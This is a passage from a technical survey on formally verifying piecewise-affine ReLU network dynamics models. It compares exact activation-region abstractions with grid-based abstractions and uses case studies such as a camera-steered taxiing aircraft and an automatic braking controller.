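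This numerical method does not prove its results, since a finite sample can miss a region that the manifold enters. Eisenmann and colleagues score each result by comparing how close trajectories come to the saddle when they start on the computed manifold and when they start at random points. Out of a best possible score of 1, the Duffing model scored 0.97, the 15-variable model 0.95 and the neuron model 0.76.

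The algorithm can also detect chaos by finding points where the stable manifold of a saddle crosses its unstable manifold, the set of states that lead away from the saddle. Eisenmann and colleagues found such crossings in a two-variable test map. If the manifolds cross at an angle, away from region borders, the model has no finite bisimulation, because the crossing creates infinitely many bounded trajectories that never converge to one another. As with the tent map, these trajectories must visit different sequences of regions, and a finite bisimulation allows only finitely many such sequences.

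### The sizes side by side

The table lists the largest or most informative case from each group. For the barrier certificates, the neurons belong to h, and the program visits only the regions on the surface h = 0.

| Study | Model | State variables | Hidden neurons | Regions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and Schwager | Oscillator, ten steps | 2 | 400 | 33,946 (2,735 visited) | Region of attraction | 1 min |
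| Vincent and Schwager | Pendulum | 2, plus torque | – | 217 | Control invariant set, 958 polyhedra | 10 h |
| Vincent and Schwager | Taxiing aircraft | 2 | – | 93,298 | Two regions of attraction, 13,805 polyhedra | 44 h for the regions alone |
| *Neural Abstractions* | Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | Safe for 2 s | 219 s |
| Edwards and colleagues | Water tanks | 6 | 16 | 16 on average | Reachable states for 1 s | 426 s on average |
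| Ren and colleagues | Barrier, nonlinear system | 3 | 192 | – | Certificate confirmed | 5.5 h |
| Ren and colleagues | Barrier, nonlinear system | 6 | 20 | – | Certificate confirmed | 5.5 h |
| Eisenmann and colleagues | Cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | 64 | Basin boundary, not proven | – |

Only models with two state variables have thousands of regions. The largest network in the six-variable studies is a two-layer barrier certificate with 24 neurons, which Ren and colleagues refuted after 8.6 hours. The 25-variable model is tractable because almost all of it is linear.

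None of these studies uses the regions as the nodes of a finite abstraction. The hybrid automata have a graph of regions, but SpaceEx tracks sets of continuous states through it instead of searching it for paths. Yang and colleagues abstracted trained networks using boxes as cells. Yordanov and his co-authors used polyhedral regions, but their systems were not trained networks.

Computing time is no obstacle for the smaller networks without control inputs. The one-step oscillator model has 248 regions, so there are 61,504 ordered pairs to test for transitions, which would take about a minute at one millisecond per linear program.

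## Can the number of regions be reduced without losing soundness?

The one-step oscillator has few enough regions to test every pair, but the camera-steered aircraft has 93,298. An engineer can shrink the graph by merging regions after listing them, by training a network with fewer regions, or by listing only the regions that trajectories can reach. Some of these methods keep the exact dynamics inside each cell. Others approximate them, and the graph is then sound only if its arrows account for a proven bound on the error.

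### Merging regions with the same map

If two neighbouring regions have the same C and d, one affine map describes the merged cell exactly. In the example network of Stargalla and colleagues, merging reduces five activation regions to three cells, or to four if every cell must be convex.

Geyer, Torrisi and Morari, in *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements*, give an algorithm that finds an equivalent PWA model with the fewest regions. It starts from the cells of a hyperplane arrangement, such as the regions of a one-layer network. Each cell has a marking that records which side of every hyperplane it lies on, which in a network is the activation pattern. The algorithm searches over these markings without solving any further LPs.

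Markings are enough because they show whether a merged cell would be convex. A group of cells forms a convex polyhedron exactly when it contains every cell with the signs that all its members share. In the seven-region network, (on, on, off) and (on, on, on) are the only regions that start with "on, on", so their union is convex. The regions (on, on, off), (on, off, off) and (off, on, off) share only the last "off". Their union is not convex because it leaves out the quadrant (off, off, off), which also has that sign.

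Finding the smallest equivalent set of regions is NP-hard in general, according to *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems* (2008), which gives two algorithms for models defined on a hyperplane arrangement. Deeper networks do not fit this assumption because the borders between their regions bend. A program can still merge the cells within each region of the earlier layers, but the result may not be the smallest possible.

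Exact merging helps only where neighbouring regions share a map, for example at carrying pairs or where a whole layer is off. It can also reduce what can be proved from the graph. The model f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x) equals 0.5x everywhere, so its two regions have the same map. If each region is its own cell, each cell's only arrow goes to itself, which proves that a positive state never becomes negative. Merging leaves a single cell, so the graph can no longer be used to prove this.

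### Merging regions with similar maps

To merge regions whose maps differ, a program can choose one affine map Ĉx + d̂ for the whole group and bound its error. On region Pᵢ the error is

(Cᵢ − Ĉ)x + (dᵢ − d̂).

Each coordinate of this vector is affine in x, so one LP finds its largest value over Pᵢ and another finds its smallest. That takes 2n LPs per region. Let uₖ be the largest value of coordinate k over all regions in the group and lₖ the smallest. Then every state x in the group satisfies

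f(x) = Ĉx + d̂ + w, with lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every k.

The error w enters the arrow test in the same way as bounded noise. If Ax ≤ b describes a polytope that contains the group, and A′y ≤ b′ describes the target cell, the LP looks for x and w with

Ax ≤ b, A′(Ĉx + d̂ + w) ≤ b′ and l ≤ w ≤ u.

The test is sound because any real move from x gives a solution, with w = f(x) − Ĉx − d̂. It may also have solutions that match no real move, so the arrows are no longer exact. Edwards and colleagues use the same idea in continuous time. If the original system already has a disturbance of size δ, they require the approximation error to be at most ε − δ, so that a total disturbance of ε covers both. Their system is nonlinear, so checking the error bound needs a solver such as dReal, whereas bounding the difference between two affine maps needs only LPs.

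Merging regions can make the abstraction too coarse to prove safety, as the tent network shows. Its three-cell graph proves that no trajectory starting below 0.8 enters [0.8, 1]. Suppose we merge the two safe cells into [0, 0.8]. On this merged cell, the affine map with the smallest worst-case error is 0.375x + 0.28125, which is off by up to 0.28125 in either direction. It maps the cell to [0.28125, 0.58125], and the error widens this to [0, 0.8625]. That interval overlaps [0.8, 1], so the proof fails.

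A map with a larger error can give a better test. The constant map 0.375 has a larger error, 0.375, but widening its image by that error gives [0, 0.75], the true image. A program can also merge the cells in the graph but keep each region's own map for the arrow tests. The merged cell then has an arrow wherever one of its regions has one, every arrow is real, and two cells are enough for the proof. This shrinks the graph but saves no LPs when computing the arrows.

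Error-bounded merging works best on thin regions, because the maps of neighbouring regions differ little near the shared border. In the seven-region network, extending the triangle's map to the strip 1 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.1 causes an error of at most 0.05 in each coordinate. Some regions in the aircraft model are natural candidates for merging, because they are so small that Vincent and Schwager drew them as dots. But merging comes after enumeration, so it would not shorten the 44 hours the program took to list the regions.

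### Grouping regions by clustering

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) reduces the number of pieces much further, to make predictions easier to explain. It first trains a wide one-hidden-layer network, the student, to imitate a deep network. It then clusters the student's activation patterns into K groups, called regimes, and fits a separate linear model to the data in each. Every regime is a union of the student's activation regions.

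On a synthetic surface with five linear pieces, REALM's regimes followed the true borders more closely than those of two competing methods. REALM was also more accurate than the other interpretable models tested on three tabular and three image data sets, though ordinary neural networks and boosted trees were still more accurate on the tabular data. The largest partition had 150 regimes.

None of this bounds the error at a given input. To support the claim that the student is approximately affine within each regime, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on test data. Their theory covers the risk that noise moves an input into another regime and the recovery of the relevant variables in each regime. It assumes that the regimes are known and that the data are exactly linear within them.

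Regions with similar activation patterns can also have dissimilar maps. If two regions of the student differ in one neuron, their matrices differ by the product of that neuron's output and input weights, which can be large. The clustering distance is the number of neurons that differ, so it doesn't depend on these weights.

A graph built on the regimes would be sound for the original deep network only with an added error bound. LPs can bound the gap between a regime's linear model and the student network on each of the student's regions, and a network verifier could bound the gap between the student and the original deep network. Computing the first bound still requires listing the student's regions.

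The finished REALM model could also serve as the dynamics model. For regression, it predicts a weighted average of the linear models, with weights that depend only on the activation pattern, so it is exactly affine on each student region but can jump at the borders. The number of different maps falls to K only if each state uses a single regime's linear model instead of an average.

### Networks with few ReLUs

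It is simpler to train a network that has few regions from the start. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, do this with an almost-linear recurrent network, or AL-RNN. Its state z has M variables, and the next state is

z′ = Az + WΦ(z) + h,

where Φ applies a ReLU to the last P variables and leaves the others unchanged. A neuron switches where its variable is zero, so the P borders are perpendicular to one another and form 2ᴾ regions, whatever M is. If all M units were ReLUs, there would be 2ᴹ regions. With M = 20 and P = 2, that is 4 regions instead of about a million. The 25-variable neuron model of Eisenmann and colleagues, with its 64 regions, belongs to the same family.

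No enumeration is needed, because every region is known in advance. The cells are axis-parallel, so the partition is a grid with one cut on each of P axes. Unlike an ordinary grid, it follows the network's borders, and the dynamics inside each cell are exact.

Brenner and colleagues trained AL-RNNs on two standard chaotic systems, as well as on a heart recording (ECG) and brain scans (fMRI). They measured accuracy by the model's long-term behavior, because small errors in a chaotic system soon make step-by-step predictions useless.

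| Data | ReLUs | Regions available | Regions used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler system | 1 | 2 | 2 | Overall structure, but not the full geometry |
| Lorenz-63 system | 2 | 4 | 3 | Overall structure, but not the full geometry |
| ECG | 2 | 4 | 3 | Nearby trajectories separate at a rate of 1.96 per second (2.19 in the data) |
| fMRI, one person | 3 | 8 | 8 | Complex activity matched reasonably well |

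The two chaotic models agree closely with the smallest piecewise-affine versions that mathematicians built by hand. The trained models' region assignments stayed almost the same across repeated training runs. With only two ReLUs, the fMRI model could not sustain the long-term activity by itself, so Brenner and colleagues reset its observed variables to the data every seven steps.

Adding ReLUs improves accuracy but also increases the number of regions. With ten ReLUs, the model reproduced the geometry of the Rössler system almost perfectly. Simulated trajectories of a ten-ReLU model visited 45 of its 1,024 regions, and four of those regions contained 80% of the points.

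Brenner and colleagues prove that a trajectory settles on a fixed point exactly when its sequence of regions becomes constant, provided that the dynamics do not diverge and no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. Corresponding results hold for cycles and for irregular motion. These theorems apply to sequences that real trajectories produce, but the graph may also allow sequences that no trajectory follows. In the Rössler graph, both regions have arrows to themselves and to each other, so the graph allows every sequence and cannot be used to prove safety until refinement splits the cells.

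The state space still has M dimensions even when there are few regions. Only some of the M state variables correspond to measurements, so a safety proof must also bound the starting values of the hidden ones. Refinement then splits cells in all M dimensions.

Control inputs can add another difficulty because an action can change which region applies. If the input enters only as a term Bu added outside the ReLUs, however, the borders depend on the state alone, and the regions can serve as cells of the state space. *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings* (2026) uses an AL-RNN to predict the effects of a controller's actions. In each of the 2ᴾ regions, one can compute the fixed points and their stability directly, which shows how a controller changes the dynamics.

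Some forecasting models may need no ReLUs at all. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, started from a model that blends several AL-RNNs and found that they could make the ReLU part fully linear. They ended with a map of two parameters, which still gave competitive forecasts of systems it had not been trained on. In its one-parameter form, the next state is

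α(z − cₛ) + cₛ₊₁,

where cₛ is the point of a recorded trajectory closest to z. The states closest to a given point form a convex polyhedron, so this map is also exactly affine on finitely many polyhedra, one for each recorded point that has a successor. It can jump at the borders.

If α is between 0 and 1, a trajectory that starts within distance r of the record stays within r of it, because the new distance to cₛ₊₁ is α times the old distance to cₛ. This gives a safety proof without a graph. The argument doesn't apply for α above 1, where Hemmer and colleagues show that chaotic behavior is possible.

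### Removing ReLUs after training

Small AL-RNNs are hard to train directly, so *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) trains a network with ten ReLUs, replaces some with linear units, and retrains it. Each replacement removes a border and merges the regions on either side.

Fixed points limit how far the number of regions can be reduced. An affine map with matrix C has only one fixed point if I − C is invertible, so a model with Q fixed points inside its regions needs at least Q regions and at least log₂ Q ReLUs. The tent map has fixed points at 0 and 0.6, so one region with such an affine map cannot reproduce both. Tamura and Tanaka's procedure tries different sets of ReLUs but never merges two visited regions that each contain a fixed point. For ten ReLUs, the search took a median of 0.2 seconds.

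They compared the procedure with direct training of small networks on four chaotic systems, using 30 random starts for each. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a minimal model and the share of true fixed points that the retrained models placed correctly.

| System | Fixed points | Regions in the smallest model | Direct training | Reduced and retrained | Fixed points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
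| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 6 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The reduced models were generally more accurate than small networks trained directly but less accurate than the ten-ReLU networks they came from. On two tasks that required remembering two or three bits, success rates rose from 48% to 92% and from 29% to 78%, though errors were again generally larger than those of the original networks.

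The counts in the table include only regions that a simulated trajectory visited. The smallest 3-scroll model has three ReLUs and therefore eight regions, and the trajectory visited five of them. A sound graph needs all eight unless there is a proof that trajectories cannot reach the other three.

A proof on the retrained network's regions holds only for that network. Transferring it to the original requires a bound on the difference between the two networks' next states. For AL-RNNs, this bound is easy to compute. Their region borders lie where a variable is zero, whatever the weights are, so each region of the smaller network is a union of regions of the original, and the difference is affine on every original region. Inside a box-shaped domain, those regions are also boxes, and a simple formula gives the largest value of an affine function on a box. If the original network has 10 ReLUs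 and 20 state variables, computing the bound takes 40,960 such evaluations and no LPs.

In an ordinary feed-forward network, a program can replace a neuron whose input has range [l, u] over the domain with the identity if l ≥ 0, or with zero if u ≤ 0, without changing f anywhere in the domain. In the seven-region network on the square [0, 2]², the first two neurons are always on, so only the third creates a border and the domain has two regions. Such replacements make enumeration faster but do not reduce the number of regions in the domain, because the replaced neurons had no border there.

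If l < 0 < u, removing the neuron changes f. The best straight-line replacement for its ReLU has a maximum error of −lu/(2(u − l)), which is about 0.045 for a neuron with range [−0.1, 1] and 0.25 for one with range [−1, 1]. In the last hidden layer, multiplying this error by the neuron's output weights gives the error in the next state, and the arrow test must be widened by that amount, as for any other error.

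For a single layer of 64 neurons with four state variables, removing one neuron eliminates 41,728 of the 679,121 regions, or about 6%. Removing half of the neurons divides the count by about 16, but the errors from all the removed neurons add up.

Training can also push neurons towards a constant state, for instance with a penalty that is positive whenever l < 0 < u. The resulting network is exact on its own regions, and any loss appears as a larger prediction error. Brenner and colleagues tested a related penalty that discourages the use of ReLUs. They ended up with the same number of ReLUs as with their usual method of adding them until accuracy levels off.

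### Listing only the regions that trajectories reach

If a safety question concerns a particular set of starting states, the graph does not need every region. A program can start with the regions that meet this set, add every region that their images meet, and repeat until there are no new regions to add. Together, these regions contain every state that a trajectory from the starting set can reach, so the graph is sound for those trajectories. It may not be sound for trajectories that start elsewhere.

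The program can start from the regions it has reached, without enumerating all regions first. It follows each region's image from cell to cell, as in the arrow tests, and computes each new region from its activation pattern. Unlike the backward search of Vincent and Schwager, this works even when f has no inverse.

In the half-open graph of the seven-region network, for example, a search from the quadrant (off, off, off) visits only that region. But this reduction can disappear because the program adds a whole region once it contains one reachable state, and then also follows states in it that no trajectory from the starting set reaches.

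To avoid this, the program can replace each full cell with a polytope that encloses the reachable states in that region. The tent map sends [0.375, 0.5] onto [0.5625, 0.75] and [0.5, 0.75] onto [0.375, 0.75], so a trajectory that starts between 0.375 and 0.75 stays there. This cannot be proved with the two full cells. If the polytopes keep growing without settling, the program has to return to full cells. The regions of an AL-RNN are unbounded, so there the program also needs either a box that trajectories cannot leave or polytopes that stay bounded.

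If the search stops early, the proof covers only as many steps as the program has completed rounds. Counting only the regions that simulations enter, as Brenner and colleagues did to get 45, gives no such guarantee. Searching only neighbouring regions is not sound either, because a search that switches one ReLU at a time could miss moves that switch several. In 30 ten-ReLU networks that Tamura and Tanaka trained on a Chua system, 209 of 7,233 observed moves between regions switched more than one ReLU at once.

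## Does exactness within cells make up for the number of cells?

The network is exactly affine within each activation region, but its weights determine how many regions there are. With a grid, the engineer chooses the number of boxes but has only bounds on the network's output in each one.

### The break-even grid

To compare the two partitions, one can ask how fine a grid must be to have as many boxes as the network has regions. The estimate below is plain arithmetic on the one-layer formula, not a published result. A network with N neurons and n state variables typically has about Nⁿ/n! regions, and a grid with k boxes per axis has kⁿ boxes. The two numbers are equal when

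k = N / (n!)^(1/n).

For large n, (n!)^(1/n) approaches n/e, so k is about e·N/n. With few variables, this approximation overestimates k. For 512 neurons and four variables, it gives 348 boxes per axis, while the full expression gives 231. The table uses the full expression.

| Neurons | 2 state variables | 4 state variables | 6 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 18 | 13 |
| 128 | 91 | 58 | 43 |
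| 512 | 362 | 231 | 171 |

Any grid coarser than the entry has fewer boxes than the network has regions. For 40 neurons and two variables, the entry corresponds to about 800 cells. For 512 neurons and four variables, it corresponds to nearly 3 billion, too many for either method.

For a fixed number of neurons, k falls as the number of state variables rises. If the network has no more neurons than state variables (N ≤ n), it has at most 2ᴺ regions, which is no more than the 2ⁿ boxes of a grid that cuts each axis once.

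Measured region counts are lower than the estimate. Vincent and Schwager's learned oscillator has 40 neurons and 248 regions, about as many as a 16 × 16 grid has boxes. Their taxiing aircraft example has 93,298 regions, about as many as a 305 × 305 grid has boxes, and their pendulum example has 217 three-dimensional regions, about as many as a 6 × 6 × 6 grid.

The estimate is too high for the oscillator mainly because it covers the whole plane instead of a bounded domain. It also leaves out the constant c in Hanin and Rolnick's theorem. For a cube with sides of length s, their upper bound on the average number of regions is (csN)ⁿ/n!, so cs multiplies k and (cs)ⁿ multiplies the number of cells.

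For the oscillator, the measured count corresponds to a factor of 0.56. With the same factor, a network would have about a tenth of the estimated number of cells in four dimensions and a thirtieth in six. A factor of 2 would give 16 times the estimate in four dimensions. The theorem gives no value for c, so finding the factor requires counting the cells.

The estimate can also be far too low for steep models composed over many steps. Ten copies of the tent t composed together have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, but the one-variable formula gives k = 20.

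### One taxiing task, two partitions

Vincent and Schwager adapted their taxiing model from networks that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) had verified with a grid in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. In the original version, the generator network that stands in for the camera has two extra inputs that vary the image, for example by changing how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

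Katz and colleagues divided positions within 11 metres of the centre line and headings within 30 degrees of it into 128 intervals each. For each resulting box, a verifier found the lowest and highest steering angles over all states in the box and all images the generator can produce there. They then used the known equations of motion to find the boxes the aircraft could enter next.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) kept this grid but analysed the network exactly inside each box. This comes close to comparing the two partitions on one model, but the cells are still boxes.

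| | Katz and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Vincent and Schwager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 16,384 boxes | 16,384 boxes | 93,298 regions |
| Domain | ±11 m, ±30° | ±11 m, ±30° | ±5 m, ±15° |
| Network inputs | 2 state variables, 2 image variables | 2 state variables, 2 image variables | 2 state variables |
| Aircraft's motion | Known equations | Known equations | A trained network |
| Inside a cell | Range of steering angles | Exact pieces of the network | One affine map |
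| Computing time | Not stated | 51 hours | 44 hours |
| Proved | Stays on the runway, settles near the centre | The same, with a smaller final set | Two regions of attraction |

The grid has about 3,700 boxes in the smaller domain, so the region partition has about 25 times as many cells there. An average region is as large as a box of 3 centimetres by 0.1 degrees, while the grid's boxes measure 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees.

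The grid analysis proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. It also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line reaches a small set of states near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results hold for every image the generator can produce with its extra inputs between −0.8 and 0.8. The region partition gave the model's three fixed points, which bounds on boxes of this size would not reveal.

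The region model has no image variables, so it produces only one image per state. Adding them would turn the regions into four-dimensional polyhedra. The generator that Katz and colleagues trained has 1,024 hidden neurons, for which the one-layer formula gives about 525,000 regions in two dimensions and 46 billion in four. The grid avoids this increase because its boxes divide only the state variables, and the verifier covers the full range of image variables for each box.

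### What exactness removed

Almost all of the error in the first grid came from combining the largest heading in each box with the largest steering angle, and the smallest with the smallest. The controller steers against the heading error, so the largest heading goes with a small steering angle. The network contributed hardly any error, because the verifier of Katz and colleagues kept splitting each box until it had computed the extreme steering angles to within 0.0001.

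The control law is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where φ is the steering angle, p the distance from the centre line in metres and θ the heading error, with both angles in degrees. For a rough calculation, suppose the controller reads p and θ perfectly and holds its command for one second. At this speed, the heading changes by about φ, so the next heading is about 0.56θ − 0.74p. Over one box, that value varies by 0.39 degrees. Treating φ and θ as independent gives a range of 0.80 degrees, about twice as wide.

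Cai and colleagues removed this error with nnenum, a verifier that follows each affine piece of a ReLU network separately and records which inputs lead to which outputs. They approximated the sine and tangent in the equations of motion with straight lines and added a bound on the resulting error. For one example box, the number of boxes reachable in one step fell from 18 to 13, and the number reachable in two steps fell from 55 to 40.

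Another error remained because, after every step, the method replaces the exact image with all the boxes it touches, which adds states that no trajectory reaches. To avoid this in every other step, Cai and colleagues joined two steps into one larger network, which reduced the number of boxes after two steps from 40 to 25. When the analysis started from the whole runway, the final set contained 661 boxes with the original method, 383 with exact analysis of one step and 240 with exact analysis of two.

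A graph on activation regions has the same problem, because it also doesn't record where in a cell the state was. Exact maps would give it the improvement from 55 boxes to 40, but the improvement from 40 to 25 requires refinement or a composed network.

Cai and colleagues' second case, a car that brakes automatically for a stopped vehicle, shows how serious this can be. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle and the car's speed, divided into a 100 × 100 grid, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Simulations found 3,463 unsafe boxes, so up to 6,537 could be safe. One-step analysis proved none of them safe, not even those where the car is far from the vehicle and barely moving.

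A slow car near the edge of its box can cross into the next box within one step, so the graph has an arrow there, another from the next box, and so on until the distance is zero, although the real car would brake long before that. Tighter bounds cannot remove these arrows, because each one matches a real move. Analysing two steps at once proved 384 boxes safe, and analysing three proved 2,669.

Making the controller act less often also helped, because the state then moves further per step. Three-step analysis left 7.4% of the boxes undecided at ten actions per second, compared with 38.7% at twenty. The slower controller was slightly worse, with 1.7% more unsafe boxes in simulation. Learned dynamics models often have short time steps too, so region graphs are likely to have the same difficulty.

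### The work in each cell

For a network with 64 neurons and four state variables, finding a region takes about 22 linear programs, and checking each possible transition takes one more. Bounding the next states from a box takes one pass of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of boxes at once. Rounding those bounds to the grid lines then gives the next boxes.

A grid can therefore have more cells for the same computing time. If a box takes a hundredth of the time a region takes, the grid can have 100 times as many cells. In two dimensions, that allows ten times as many boxes per axis. In six dimensions, it allows only 2.2 times as many, so the time saved per box helps much less.

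However, published computing times show that a single pass is often too loose. Cai and colleagues took 51 hours for 16,384 boxes, or 11 seconds per box, while Vincent and Schwager needed 1.7 seconds per region. The comparison is biased towards regions because the boxes had the two extra image inputs. The hardware also differed, and Cai and colleagues added up times from several machines.

Runs on the braking system with the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN took 45 seconds of GPU time per box for a convolutional network and 16 minutes for a transformer, which also multiplies state-dependent values. For each output, Cai and colleagues simulated the box to find a minimum range for the output, then widened it one grid line at a time until the verifier could prove that the output stays inside it. This takes several verifier calls per box, and each call may involve many passes.

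### Verifiers that split only where they must

A complete verifier always gives the right answer if it has enough time. If a fast bound does not settle the question, the verifier splits the box, or picks a neuron that can switch inside the box and treats its on and off states separately. In the worst case, it ends up splitting the box into its activation regions.

The seven-region network shows the difference in effort. On the box where both coordinates lie between 0.2 and 0.4, no neuron can switch, so one pass with linear expressions gives the exact map. On the box where both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, only the third neuron can switch, so the verifier has at most two cases to check and never handles the other five regions.

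If the borders where N neurons switch are spread evenly across the domain, a box 1/k as wide as the domain meets about N/k of them. For the 40-neuron oscillator on a grid with 128 boxes per axis, a box meets at most about 0.3 borders on average. At least two thirds of the boxes would then contain no border, and a single pass would be exact on each. With 1,024 neurons, a box would meet about eight borders, which can divide it into at most 37 pieces when there are two state variables.

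This weakens the case for using activation regions as cells. A fine grid with a complete verifier gets most of the exactness and does the extra work only in boxes where region borders affect the answer.

In Vincent and Schwager's test, region enumeration beat the complete verifier Marabou on the collision-warning networks. They ran every program on one processor core, so the result doesn't show how region enumeration compares with verifiers designed for graphics processors.

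### Maps that can be used again

The main reply to the argument from verifiers is that an affine map can be reused for many questions, whereas a verifier's answer applies to one question about one box. Vincent and Schwager used one set of maps to find the taxiing model's fixed points, test for invertibility and compute all 51 preimage steps, without analysing the network again.

The cost of analysing several steps shows the difference most clearly. Joining two steps raised the time that Cai and colleagues needed from 51 to 3,955 hours, or about 77 times as long. The joined network was twice as deep and had two more image inputs. With stored maps, the states that go from region Pᵢ to region Pⱼ have the two-step map

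x ↦ CⱼCᵢx + Cⱼdᵢ + dⱼ,

which takes one matrix product and needs no further pass through the network. The number of pairs can still grow quickly, but finding each pair takes only one linear program.

Reuse also makes refinement easier, because the parts of a split region keep its C and d. When a program splits a box, it has to bound the network again on both halves, unless the original bound was exact.

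A grid's graph can also be reused for any new specification whose borders follow the grid lines. Verifiers like nnenum compute an affine map for every piece they visit, so they can provide more than a yes or no answer. Cai and colleagues used these maps to find the next boxes. A program that saved the maps would have the network's pieces inside every box, cut along the grid lines, and could compute fixed points and preimages from them.

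### Errors that neither partition removes

The cells are exact for the network but not for the physical system, so a proof about the system still needs the margin ε that Yang and colleagues add for prediction error. This margin does not depend on the partition, whereas bounding error shrinks as the boxes get smaller. Below some box size, the bounding error that exact maps remove is therefore smaller than ε.

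In the seven-region network, for example, when both coordinates lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the exact lower bound on the first coordinate of the next state is 0.4. The triangle relaxation gives 0.35, which is looser by 0.05. On the smaller box, where both coordinates lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the relaxation is looser by 0.025. If the network's predictions can be wrong by 0.05, the widening needed to cover that error is twice the relaxation's bounding error on the smaller box.

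Bounding error can still determine whether a proof succeeds, and it can add up over many steps. But prediction error affects every transition, including those from cells where no neuron switches.

The taxiing models are several approximations away from an aircraft. Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 flight simulator images covering a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Verifiers could not handle that generator, so they trained a smaller one to imitate it. They then measured how far each training image was from the closest image the smaller generator could produce. These distances show which images the proof may have missed, but they do not give an ε for the next state.

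Vincent and Schwager then introduced an error that the grid does not have. They replaced the equations of motion, which contain a sine and a tangent, with a trained ReLU network to make the whole system piecewise affine. They report no bound on the difference between the two. In this case, removing the bounding error required approximating equations that were known exactly.

Such a model is also unlikely to be accurate enough for regions 3 centimetres wide to mean much physically. Katz and colleagues plotted the controller's estimates of position and heading against the true values, and the estimates were noisy. Many of the borders between regions probably reflect details of the trained networks that would change with retraining.

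### Where each partition has the advantage

Activation regions have the clearest advantage over grids when a network has few ReLUs and many state variables. The almost-linear network with 20 state variables, for example, has four regions, while even a grid with a single cut per axis would have about a million boxes. Refinement can remove this advantage.

Having few regions is a strict condition for an ordinary network. In the six-variable tests of *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, going from 16 to 24 neurons in two layers raised the time from 348 to 31,113 seconds, a factor of about 90, although the one-layer formula gives only 13 times as many regions. A grid with as many boxes as the larger network has regions would have about eight boxes per axis. These times are for checking certificates on a nonlinear system, not for building a graph, but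 they show how tightly six dimensions limit the size of the network.

Activation regions also suit small networks with two or three state variables. The oscillator's 248 cells are fewer than most useful grids would have, and each has an exact map.

Regions also have an advantage over grids on stability questions, for a different reason. Proving that trajectories converge to a point requires knowing how the model behaves arbitrarily close to that point. A grid can prove that trajectories end up in a small set of boxes, such as the 240 in the taxiing example, but not what they do inside that set. If a stable fixed point lies inside a region, the region's matrix C is enough to prove that nearby states converge to it.

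Grids suit large networks better, because the number of boxes doesn't depend on the number of neurons. The transformer version of the braking system, with 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, isn't piecewise affine, so it has no activation regions in the sense used here. On a grid of 10,000 boxes, Cai and colleagues still proved 5,707 safe with three-step analysis and left 7.8% undecided, although this took about 3,600 hours of computing. Grids also have an advantage when there are extra inputs for noise, weather or lighting, since these add dimensions to the regions but not to the grid.

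Grids also do better when the specification is coarse. For the handwriting networks of Yang and colleagues, the formula gives 211 regions, but fewer than 30 boxes were enough for the statements they checked. In the taxiing task, Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of every box, reducing the grid to 4,096 boxes. Two-step analysis still proved that an aircraft starting within 9 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line stays on the runway. One-step analysis failed on this grid, even though it treated the network exactly.
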